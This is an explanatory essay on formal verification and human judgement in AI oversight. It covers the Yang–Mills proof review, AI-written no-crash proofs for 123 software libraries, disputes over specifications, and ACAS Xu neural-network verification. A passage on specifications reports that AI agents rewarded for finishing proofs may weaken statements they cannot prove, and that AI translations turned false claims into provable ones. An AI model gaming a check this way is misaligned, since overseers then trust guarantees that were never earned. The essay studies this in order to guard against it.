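# Formal proof and human judgement in overseeing AI in real-world domains

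## What a proof settles and what it leaves to judgement

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers routinely use it to find faults in circuits, and some programmers use it for software whose failure would be expensive or dangerous. More recently, researchers have tried to extend it to AI systems, which now read medical images, steer vehicles and carry out tasks on the internet with little supervision. Most oversight of these systems is judgement-based, meaning that people, sometimes with help from AI, weigh evidence and decide without a proof. A hospital committee does this when it reads trial results before buying a diagnostic tool, and so does a regulator who hears complaints about a bank's lending model.

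A proof can cover every input that a system could receive, which testing usually cannot do. But the proof holds only under stated assumptions, so even with a thoroughly verified system, people must judge whether to believe those assumptions.

### The parts of a verification

For example, an insulin pump runs a program that reads a glucose sensor and decides how much insulin to release. That program is the *system*. The *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the system must or must not do. Here it might be that the pump never releases more than ten units of insulin in any 60 minutes. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the surroundings the engineers assume the system acts in. It might include the assumptions that each turn of the motor pushes out a fixed amount of fluid and that the clock keeps correct time. A proof then shows that the program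 meets the specification in all surroundings that fit the world model.

"Proof" here has the strict sense that the mathematician David Hilbert defined about a hundred years ago, which *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) revisits. A proof in this sense is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, *A* and "if *A*, then this statement". Mathematicians almost never write this way for one another because the list would be far too long to read. The number of steps is also why people leave the checking of such proofs to software, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

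A *proof checker* is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. It does not find proofs, and its result does not depend on who or what wrote them. If an AI system that is often wrong submits a thousand invalid proofs and one valid one, a sound checker will accept only the valid one. This is much of the reason formal verification appeals to people who distrust AI.

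Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular checker among mathematicians. Writing proofs for such checkers used to be slow. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that AI generated in 11 days.

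The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it seems to mean: the checker, the specification, the world model and the hardware. Any of these could be faulty. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, points out that Lean itself has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept a proof of something false. The post also reports a more mundane difficulty in checking the Fermat proof. Anthropic had asked the blogger to look at it, but the blogger's own computer ran out of memory. The blogger could confirm that the code compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

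### Three questions

Anyone who relies on a verified system is relying on the answers to three separate questions.

1. *Does the system meet the specification?* Mathematics can answer this, and a proof checker can confirm the answer.
2. *Does the world model match the world?* This is an empirical matter, for measurement, testing and experience in use. The difference between the world model and the world is the *model gap*.
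3. *Does the specification say what people want?* People have to judge this. The difference between what the specification says and what people want is the *specification gap*.

An air bubble in the pump's tube would create a model gap, because a turn of the motor would then push out less insulin than it does in the world model. The specification gap is easier to overlook. A limit of ten units an hour may be safe for one patient and far too much for a small child. The specification also sets no minimum dose, so a pump that never releases insulin satisfies it.

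The width of the model gap depends on the field. It tends to be narrow for a software library, which interacts mostly with other software, and engineers can now produce machine-checked proofs about such libraries in quantity. It is wide wherever a system deals with patients, weather or traffic. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Nobody had proved anything about that tool, but a proof that used the validation data as its model of the world would have contained the same error.

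Specification gaps occur even in pure mathematics. Xena gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip would do little harm, since a sound checker would reject any attempted proof of a false statement.

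The more dangerous mistake is to make a statement too easy to prove. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made this mistake on purpose with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes and was still unproved at the time of the experiment. Karazoupis wrote a version that uses a subtraction in place of an exact equation. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 minus 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six of the checks that Karazoupis ran. A separate count using ordinary arithmetic covered 999,998 even numbers and found the solution false for 999,997 of them, all but 6. The checkers made no mistake, because the statement they were given was true, but that statement was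 not Goldbach's conjecture.

### How far a proof can lower the risk

The three questions combine into a simple bound on the probability of harm. Some notation first:

- *H* is the event that the system causes a given harm over some fixed period, say a year of use.
- *A* is the event that all the assumptions behind the proof hold: the world model fits, the specification rules out the harm that people care about, and the checker and hardware work.
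- *e* is the ceiling that the proof places on the probability of harm if the assumptions hold, so that P(*H* given *A*) ≤ *e*.
- *d* is the probability, in people's judgement, that at least one assumption fails, so that P(not *A*) = *d*.

Harm can come about with the assumptions intact or with some assumption broken, so

P(*H*) = P(*H* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*H* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The first product is at most *e*, because P(*A*) cannot exceed 1. The second is at most *d*, because the probability of harm after an assumption fails cannot exceed 1 either. Therefore

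P(*H*) ≤ *e* + *d*.

Suppose that the proof gives *e* = 0.000001 and that people estimate *d* at 0.01. The total is 0.010001, or about 1%, and the human estimate *d* makes up 99.99% of it. If engineers improved the proof so that *e* was a thousand times smaller, the total would fall only to 0.010000001. If they spent the same effort on testing the sensor and the motor, and this halved *d*, the total would fall to 0.005001. Many proofs show that the specification can never fail while the assumptions hold, rather than giving a probability of failure. In those cases *e* is zero and the bound is *d*.

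The proof is still useful. If people without a proof would have put the risk at 5% even with every assumption intact, their bound would have been 6%, and the proof lowers it to about 1%. But the bound does rule out quoting one in a million as the risk of the system.

The true risk may be well below this bound, since a broken assumption often does no damage. If engineers can argue that at most one failure in ten leads to harm, the second term shrinks to 0.001 and the total to about 0.1%, though the one-in-ten figure is also a judgement. People can also split *d* into parts, perhaps 0.6% for the world model, 0.3% for the specification and 0.1% for the checker and hardware. The sum is a valid upper bound on *d* whether or not the failures are independent, and people can use the split to see where further work would help most.

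The least certain number in the calculation is *d*. It can't be derived from a theorem, and a new kind of system may have no record of past failures from which to estimate it. Two careful experts could estimate it at 1% and 10%, which would give different bounds.

### A checked proof and five physicists

In the autumn of 2026 a group of experts had to do this kind of judging in public, on a problem in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have calculated with the quantum version for decades, but nobody had shown that it exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, by Jaffe and Witten, is the description of the problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. It begins with the reminder that in quantum mechanics a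 particle's position and velocity become operators on an abstract space, and familiar notions such as a particle's path no longer apply. Defining the object one is looking for is therefore a good part of the difficulty.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its models had proved existence, the first part of the prize problem. Lausson (2026) reported in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique*, for the French news site Numerama, that at first only five physicists were allowed to read the proof. They were Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov, the Nobel laureate David Gross, who chaired the group, and Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the problem description.

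The proof came in a Lean version, so the committee did not need to follow the derivation line by line. The specification gap remained. A theorem of pure mathematics has essentially no model gap, and whether Yang–Mills theory describes nature is a separate question, which physicists test in laboratories. On 3 November Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the written argument.

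Douglas and colleagues reported the outcome on 25 November. They wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee drew up stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The claim was therefore right, but the original theorem and the computer's check of its proof were not enough to establish it.

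The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. This took people who knew the literature. More checking in Lean, or in any other proof checker, could not have revealed the problem, because a derivation is equally valid whoever thought of its parts first.

Mathematicians had been pressing the committee to publish the secret proof. Lausson (2026) reported this in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* on 5 November, when the plan was to release the Lean version first and the 1,147 written pages later. Douglas and colleagues defended a short, fixed delay so that a proof can appear with an account of what it does and does not establish, but conceded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. Pending a wider discussion among physicists, they released everything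 else they held from OpenAI, marked as unassessed and with the known problems attached. According to the *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from KITP, the Santa Barbara institute where Gross works, the AI result also bears on quantum chromodynamics, the full theory of the strong force, and on completions of the Standard Model of particle physics.

The committee was sensible to compare the formal version with the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, studied what happens when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean. The translation usually counts as successful if Lean accepts it, but an AI system can get a proof accepted by changing its meaning. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving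 the ambiguities of mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. The Lean proof still establishes its theorem if the Lean file states that theorem correctly, even if the written argument is flawed. The mismatch misleads people who read the written argument and assume that Lean has checked it.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. By Xena's count, about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but for around 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, though a hurried reader might have assumed so. For example, one paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from inside the paper. Checking still had some value, since the three papers later retracted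 because of a sign error all lacked Lean code.

Reading a formal statement can itself take a lot of work. The company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the catalogue of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement is one paragraph long but depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups in the catalogue.

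### What people can weigh

For some questions, judgement is more or less a stopgap until somebody writes a formula. But people also use it every day to answer, tolerably well, questions for which no formula is in prospect.

One reason is that people apply concepts that nobody can define. Nesterov uses the example of telling cats from dogs in pictures. A neural network can do it, but no human can look at the numbers inside the network and explain which curves or contrasts make the difference. Nobody can define "cat" in terms of pixels either, so there is no definition against which to prove the network correct. Yet people agree almost perfectly about cats, and can tell at a glance when the network has got one wrong. "Pedestrian", "reckless", "misleading" and "proper credit" are also concepts of this sort.

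People can also realize partway through that they have been asking the wrong question, whereas a proof checker takes the statement as given. The Yang–Mills committee received one test and decided that it needed a harder one. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman describes a milder case in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). A senior colleague, hearing about a problem for the first time, identified in one conversation the extra hypotheses it would need, which Friedman and his advisor had taken months to find. Friedman attributes this to intuition that the colleague had built up and corrected over many years, and it is hard to see how one would write a requirement for that intuition into a specification.

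Friedman's larger argument draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who resists until forced to accept it. Lean mechanises part of the skeptic's role. But in Friedman's view, a person who accepts a theorem because it has a certificate has taken it on authority and missed the understanding that comes from trying to refute it. Many users of a verified system don't need that understanding. A patient, for example, just wants the pump to work. The argument has more force for overseers, since someone who has never tried to break a specification is poorly placed to estimate *d*.

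In practice, people overseeing AI also decide whether a benefit to many justifies a risk to a few, and whether those few have been heard. They give reasons for their decisions, and others can dispute those reasons and hold them responsible afterwards. Engineers in high-risk industries often write such reasoning down in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

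Judgement has failings that a proof checker lacks. Two experts may disagree about the same evidence, and the same expert may decide differently when tired. People who work with machines are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when they should have rejected it. Nobody can check a judgement by rerunning it mechanically. Judgement is also slow. Five physicists needed weeks for one theorem, and 722 papers would have taken them decades.

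### Tasks with a check and tasks without one

That last difficulty grows as AI produces more work, but it grows more for some tasks than others. Some tasks are *verifiable*, meaning that an easy and reliable test shows whether the work succeeded, such as checking that a proof compiles or a program passes its tests. Others are *open-ended*, meaning that somebody has to read the work and judge it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on the two.

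They raise it in a discussion of how to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. They point out that most evaluations use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that AI has improved fast on those tasks. Their own project, CRUX, instead gives AI agents long, messy tasks, including open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

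That is thin evidence for a trend, because it comes from one early round of trials. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models. Some of the apparent difference could also come from measurement, since a reviewer's verdict is less exact than a score on a verifiable task. Still, a difference is plausible because a developer can train a model against an automatic test millions of times but cannot ask a panel of experts for millions of opinions.

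If the chasm is real, a strong record on verifiable tasks would be weak evidence about how the same system behaves on open-ended ones. An overseer who sees an AI prove hard theorems should not assume that it will draft a sound treatment plan. AI would also be least able to help where overseers most need help. It can already write proofs at a scale no human team could match, which lowers *e* with little human effort. But lowering *d* is largely open-ended work, such as asking whether a specification captures what people care about or whether a world model has left something out. If AI is weaker at this work, people have less reason to rely on its advice and must do more of it themselves.

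Part of an open-ended question becomes verifiable when people manage to state another requirement precisely, as the Yang–Mills committee did with its stronger tests. Most practical fields end up with *partial verification*, in which engineers prove some properties of a system, or the correctness of some components, and people test or judge the rest.

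## Proofs that 123 software libraries do not crash

A software library is a collection of functions that other programs call, for example to unpack a compressed file or open an image. A fault in a popular library exposes every program that uses it. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) justifies the work by arguing that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences no longer suffice, and that programmers therefore need ways to prove that code has no bugs.

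The theorems show only that certain test programs built from these libraries never crash if a list of conditions holds.

### From a random test to a theorem

All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for failures. Somebody first has to write a fuzz test, a short program that passes a block of bytes to a function in the library. A fuzz test for an image library might try to open the bytes as an image file. Its writer doesn't need to specify what the image should look like, because the test fails only if the program crashes, uses memory it isn't allowed to use, or breaks an *assertion*, a condition that a programmer wrote into the code and expects always to hold.

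Fuzzing finds many bugs but can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If a program crashes only when eight particular bytes have specific values, a random input has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of triggering the crash. At a million inputs a second, the average wait would be more than half a million years. Real fuzzers do better because they detect when an input reaches new code and then test variations on it. That helps little if the program compares all eight bytes at once, since an input with seven correct bytes gets no further than an input with none.

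Anthropic and Theorem turned each fuzz test into a theorem about all inputs up to a certain size. Let *T* be the compiled test program and *B* the set of all blocks of bytes smaller than 64 MB. The theorem is:

For every *b* in *B*, *T* exits normally on input *b*, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 fuzz tests, and that the work took a few weeks. The number of members in *B* has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could prove such a theorem by running *T* on each one. The proof has to show what is true at each point in the program for any input.

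Suppose a function copies *n* bytes from the input into a 256-byte block of memory. Proving that it never writes outside the block requires an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the copying starts and that each step keeps true. Here the invariant is that the function has copied at most *n* bytes so far. If the program has already checked that *n* ≤ 256, then every byte goes inside the block. The argument takes a few lines and covers every input.

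Now suppose the proof gets stuck because nothing established so far implies that *n* ≤ 256. The check may be in the function that calls this one, in which case the program is fine and Claude has to find and add the missing step in the proof. But if nobody wrote the check, an input with *n* = 300 will overwrite whatever lies next in memory. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers have long used to take over programs. When Claude found a bug of this sort, it patched the library and went back to proving.

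Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on the Russian technology news site OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Anthropic notes that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. For many users these fixes may matter more than the proofs, since they help anyone who installs the new version, on any kind of computer.

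Whoever maintains the library also has to judge whether each repaired function still does its job. If a patch made an image library refuse every file, the test program would exit normally on every input and the theorem would be true, as with the insulin pump that never releases insulin. An assertion in the test might catch such a crude patch, but many tests don't have one.

### The cost of a proof

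Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof checker older than Lean. They total about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or roughly 750,000 for each fuzz test. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because Rocq checks them.

Before AI could write proofs about software, they were extremely expensive. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Kleppmann (2025) calculates in *Prediction* that this came to 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of C. He guesses that a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. For most software, living with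 the bugs was cheaper, particularly because users, rather than developers, bore much of their cost.

The two efforts are not directly comparable, because the seL4 team proved something much stronger. Its theorem establishes *functional correctness*, meaning that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. A kernel that never crashed but let one program read another's passwords could satisfy a theorem like those about the 123 libraries, but not a specification that required the two programs to be kept apart.

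DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tried seL4 in aircraft and ground vehicles under its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which started in 2012. One of the aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers used seL4 to divide the software on its mission computer into compartments. They then gave professional hackers control of the compartment that ran the camera, and the hackers could not get from there to the systems that flew the helicopter. Most of the helicopter's software had no proof, but seL4 did, and it kept the compartments apart so that a fault in the camera software would not spread. People still had to judge whether the software was divided in the right places.

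### What the theorems leave out

The world model in the proofs about the 123 libraries is a simplified computer. It has a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical description of how the Linux operating system responds to requests. The test program that runs on it is *single-threaded*, meaning that it does one thing at a time. Many real programs run several threads at once, and two threads that change the same memory at the same moment can cause a crash that neither would cause alone.

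The test program is also *statically linked*, which means it contains its own copy of all the library code it needs. Most programs on an ordinary Linux computer are *dynamically linked*, which means they load shared code from the machine when they start. The code that runs may then differ from the code in the proof. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries with dynamic linking, on x86 or ARM processors, and with a different version of the C library, which provides the basic functions that nearly every C program depends on. The proofs used musl instead of the more common glibc.

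A theorem about a fuzz test also does not cover the whole library. It guarantees nothing about functions that the test never calls, and a function tested with one group of settings may still crash with another. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of tests that Claude could not prove, so the total of 239 does not include every test Claude tried. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem is about the patched version. Anthropic is also publishing the proofs for tests that needed no code changes, together with components that outsiders must trust, and has invited outsiders to check the work.

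Eight days after the announcement, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof that removes some of these restrictions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes it as the first published machine-checked proof about a complete run of a statically linked x86 program that uses glibc. The proof covers the run from when Linux starts the program, through glibc's set-up, to when the program exits.

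| | The 123-library proofs | The x86 proof by Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V | x86, but one specific model |
| C library | musl | glibc |
| Linking | Static | Static |
| Threads | One | One |
| Memory | A fixed amount | Linux never refuses a request for more |
| Code covered | 239 fuzz tests from 123 libraries | A few example programs |
| Property | Normal exit on every input under 64 MB | Every run that reaches the main program ends in a specified way |

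The x86 proof therefore narrows the model gap for the processor and the C library, but not for threads or linking. It is presented as a research preview and covers far less code.

Changing the processor and C library took a good deal of work. Before a simple C program reaches its own first instruction, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. One function it runs, `strcmp`, compares two pieces of text. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions. For the processor Zellic chose, glibc picks a version with 316 instructions, hand-optimised for speed. On a different x86 processor, glibc might pick another version, in which case the proof would not apply.

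Zellic's theorem allows the program to get stuck or crash during glibc's start-up, as long as it does nothing forbidden, such as printing text it shouldn't. Leip states this openly, but someone who had read only that the proof covers every run "end to end" could easily miss it.

### Crashes and other bugs

A program that never crashes could still be useless, even on a computer that matched the world model perfectly. For example, a function could accept every password, or a calendar could put every appointment on the wrong day, without crashing.

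Programmers call mistakes of this sort logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as violations of the implicit rules about how software should behave. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. A fuzzer can detect a crash in any program, but it can detect a wrong date only if it is given the right one. The study tested four ways of having AI models look for logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. In that method, a form of judgement-based oversight, the AI reads the code and forms a view of what the code was meant to do.

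Assertions in a fuzz test can extend a proof to cover some aspects of correctness as well as crashes. If a test compresses data, expands it again and asserts that the result equals the original, then proving that no assertion fails also proves that the expanded data matches the original. The strength of each of the 239 theorems therefore depends on how much the writer of the fuzz test asserted, possibly years before anyone planned to prove anything about it.

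OpenNET reports that Claude went further in one part of the same project, proving that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to the format's published standard, RFC 1950. This was possible because engineers had defined the format in writing decades earlier.

Cryptography is another field with precise written requirements. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes proofs about the software library behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. The proofs cover the library's compiled code for ARM processors, the type in nearly all phones. One of the proven properties is forward secrecy, which means roughly that a thief who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after a theft. Cryptographers had defined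 these properties exactly long before, and they are much closer to what users of a messaging app want than "does not crash" is. The team at Google proved them without changing the library's code.

### What people still have to trust

The three projects all proved properties of compiled programs. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor. Compilers have many bugs, and a proof about the source code is of little use if the compiler mistranslates it. A proof about the instructions does not require trusting the compiler. The same mathematical description of the processor can also be used for programs written in any language.

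Keles (2026) welcomes this in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem. The trusted base still includes descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and both need checking against how the real systems behave. Keles also points out that seL4 and CompCert, a verified C compiler, had bugs even though experts had reviewed both at length and built other verified systems on top of them.

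Something similar happened with a newer program, a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved properties of without human help. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes how its author fuzzed the program and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. The proofs had assumed that this code was correct.

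The Signal project's proofs run to about 6.5 million lines. They rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which people have to read because the proof checker cannot verify that they are right. That is only 0.4% of the total, but it is three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel in 2009, and a mistake in those lines could make the theorems misleading. In terms of the bound *e* + *d*, these projects bring *e* down to zero, and a reader who wants to estimate *d* could start with those 26,000 lines.

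### The dispute over specifications

If AI can write the proofs, the hard part that remains may be deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this is already the bottleneck. They work at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, and were responding to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Cherny had asked Claude to translate one of the company's own toolkits into Lean and look for problems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes.

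Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but they object that finding bugs does not show that the remaining code is correct. For example, before anyone can prove that a queue shared by several threads is correct, someone has to decide whether "correct" means that items come out in the order they went in, that no thread waits forever, or something else. Someone also has to decide whether to assume that the computer can run out of memory.

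They also collect evidence that AI is unreliable at this part of the work. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, it largely reproduced the appendix of the paper that introduced the underlying algorithm. The description passed every automatic check but described little of Etcd itself. Across the leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code.

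A smaller example shows how translation can turn a false statement into a true one. Researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The system translated the statement into Lean but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false conclusion. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent got 89.5% of its formal statements of graduate-level mathematics to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Having a second AI review the first one's work helps, but in a study of program specifications, AI reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

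Errors of this kind may not be random, because an AI agent rewarded in training for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken a statement it can't prove. To guard against this, the Signal project had one agent write the specifications under human guidance and accepted other agents' proofs only if they proved the approved version.

When a proof took years, a researcher's reputation depended on having proved something worthwhile, so readers could usually assume that the theorem was not trivial. Keles worries that this assumption is no longer safe, and guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand. Keles would like people to stop using the phrase and instead say which properties of a program they have proved and what they had to trust. Keles also doubts that every kind of software can be fully specified, and compares a database to a car's engine,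 whose job engineers can define, and a user interface to the car's seat, whose quality depends on taste and comfort and can't be defined by a formula.

The optimists mostly agree that specifications are now the harder problem, but see this as progress. Kleppmann predicted the shift in December 2025 and argued that writing a specification is far easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand. The verification company Galois argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that verification can spread to ordinary software if AI automates its most difficult and time-consuming part, and that security may then no longer depend on racing to patch the next vulnerability.

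Part of the dispute is about which number to look at, and both sides can be right. Suppose a project once took 2 person-years of work on the specification and 18 on the proof. If AI cuts the proof work to almost nothing, the specification goes from a tenth of the work to nearly all of it, which is the sceptics' point. The total work also falls to about a tenth of what it was, which is the optimists' point.

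They do disagree about whether AI can take over writing the specification as well. Kleppmann expects AI to help translate between ordinary and formal language, and calls the danger of losing something in translation "a manageable risk". The figures Tolmach and Klaus collected suggest that people can't yet leave that to AI. Those figures could improve quickly, as the ones for proofs did, but progress may be slower because writing a specification is open-ended.

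Theorem's own answer is to avoid writing new specifications where possible. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes a program in Rocq and automatically generates the condition that any correct translation of it into Lean must meet, so the old program serves as the specification for the new one. The company argues that much everyday programming is similar, since a change to a large program usually has to preserve most of its existing behaviour. The 123-library project similarly took its specifications from fuzz tests that people had already written. This method takes little work and is hard for an AI to cheat, but any mistakes in the old program or test carry over into the specification.

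The programming language Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, and in practice Python code means whatever the program CPython does when running it. In the October project, Claude wrote a new interpreter for part of the language, with a proof that it matches a formal description of CPython's behaviour. To check whether the description was right, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through CPython and the new interpreter. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The roughly 850 programs on which they differed all involved parts of the language where the team already knew of discrepancies.

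Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy CPython into Lean, line by line. They tested each copied function against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proofs, and a second agent had to approve the result. By November 2026 the agents had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of the program. One function counts the numbers in a range, such as the 4 numbers from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3. The original C code assumes that the step is never zero, and so does every proof about the Lean copy.

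The copying led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. A crash is clearly a fault, but the manual offers little guidance on many of the odder cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is searching it. A faithful copy reproduces the odd behaviour, so Python's maintainers have to decide whether it is a mistake or part of the language.

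## A neural network that keeps aircraft apart

All large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. Its planned successor, ACAS X, has a version for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu uses the distance, direction and speed of an approaching aircraft, called the *intruder*, to choose one of five pieces of advice. "Clear of conflict" means stay on course, and the other four are turns to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second).

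The designers built a mathematical model of encounters, computed the best advice for each situation in it, and stored the answers in a table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified flight hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that 45 small networks can replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It takes five measurements as input and computes a score for each of five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

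The networks don't copy the table exactly. The table covers a finite grid of situations, while a network also computes scores for everything in between. This can improve the advice. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) shows a simulated encounter in which the network raised the alarm seven seconds earlier than the table and so avoided a near-collision. But a network can also give bad advice in a situation that lies between two where its advice looks fine. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and even that many leave some situations untested.

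### Why such a network can be checked

Each unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, *z*. If *z* is negative, the unit is off and outputs zero; otherwise it is on and outputs *z*. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and a computer can quickly find the largest value that formula takes over a range of inputs.

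For example, take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁).

Suppose the specification requires that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation is to track the range of each quantity. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the requirement. For *y* to reach 2, *x*₁ would have to be both larger than *x*₂ by 1 and smaller by 1, which is impossible, but tracking each range separately doesn't rule it out.

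Splitting the problem into two cases solves it:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second unit outputs zero, and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the first unit outputs zero, and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1.

These cases cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds. If the specified limit had been 0.9, the same calculation would have produced a *counterexample*, an input that breaks the requirement. One such input is *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, which gives *y* = 1.

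A network with *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method is fast on every network.

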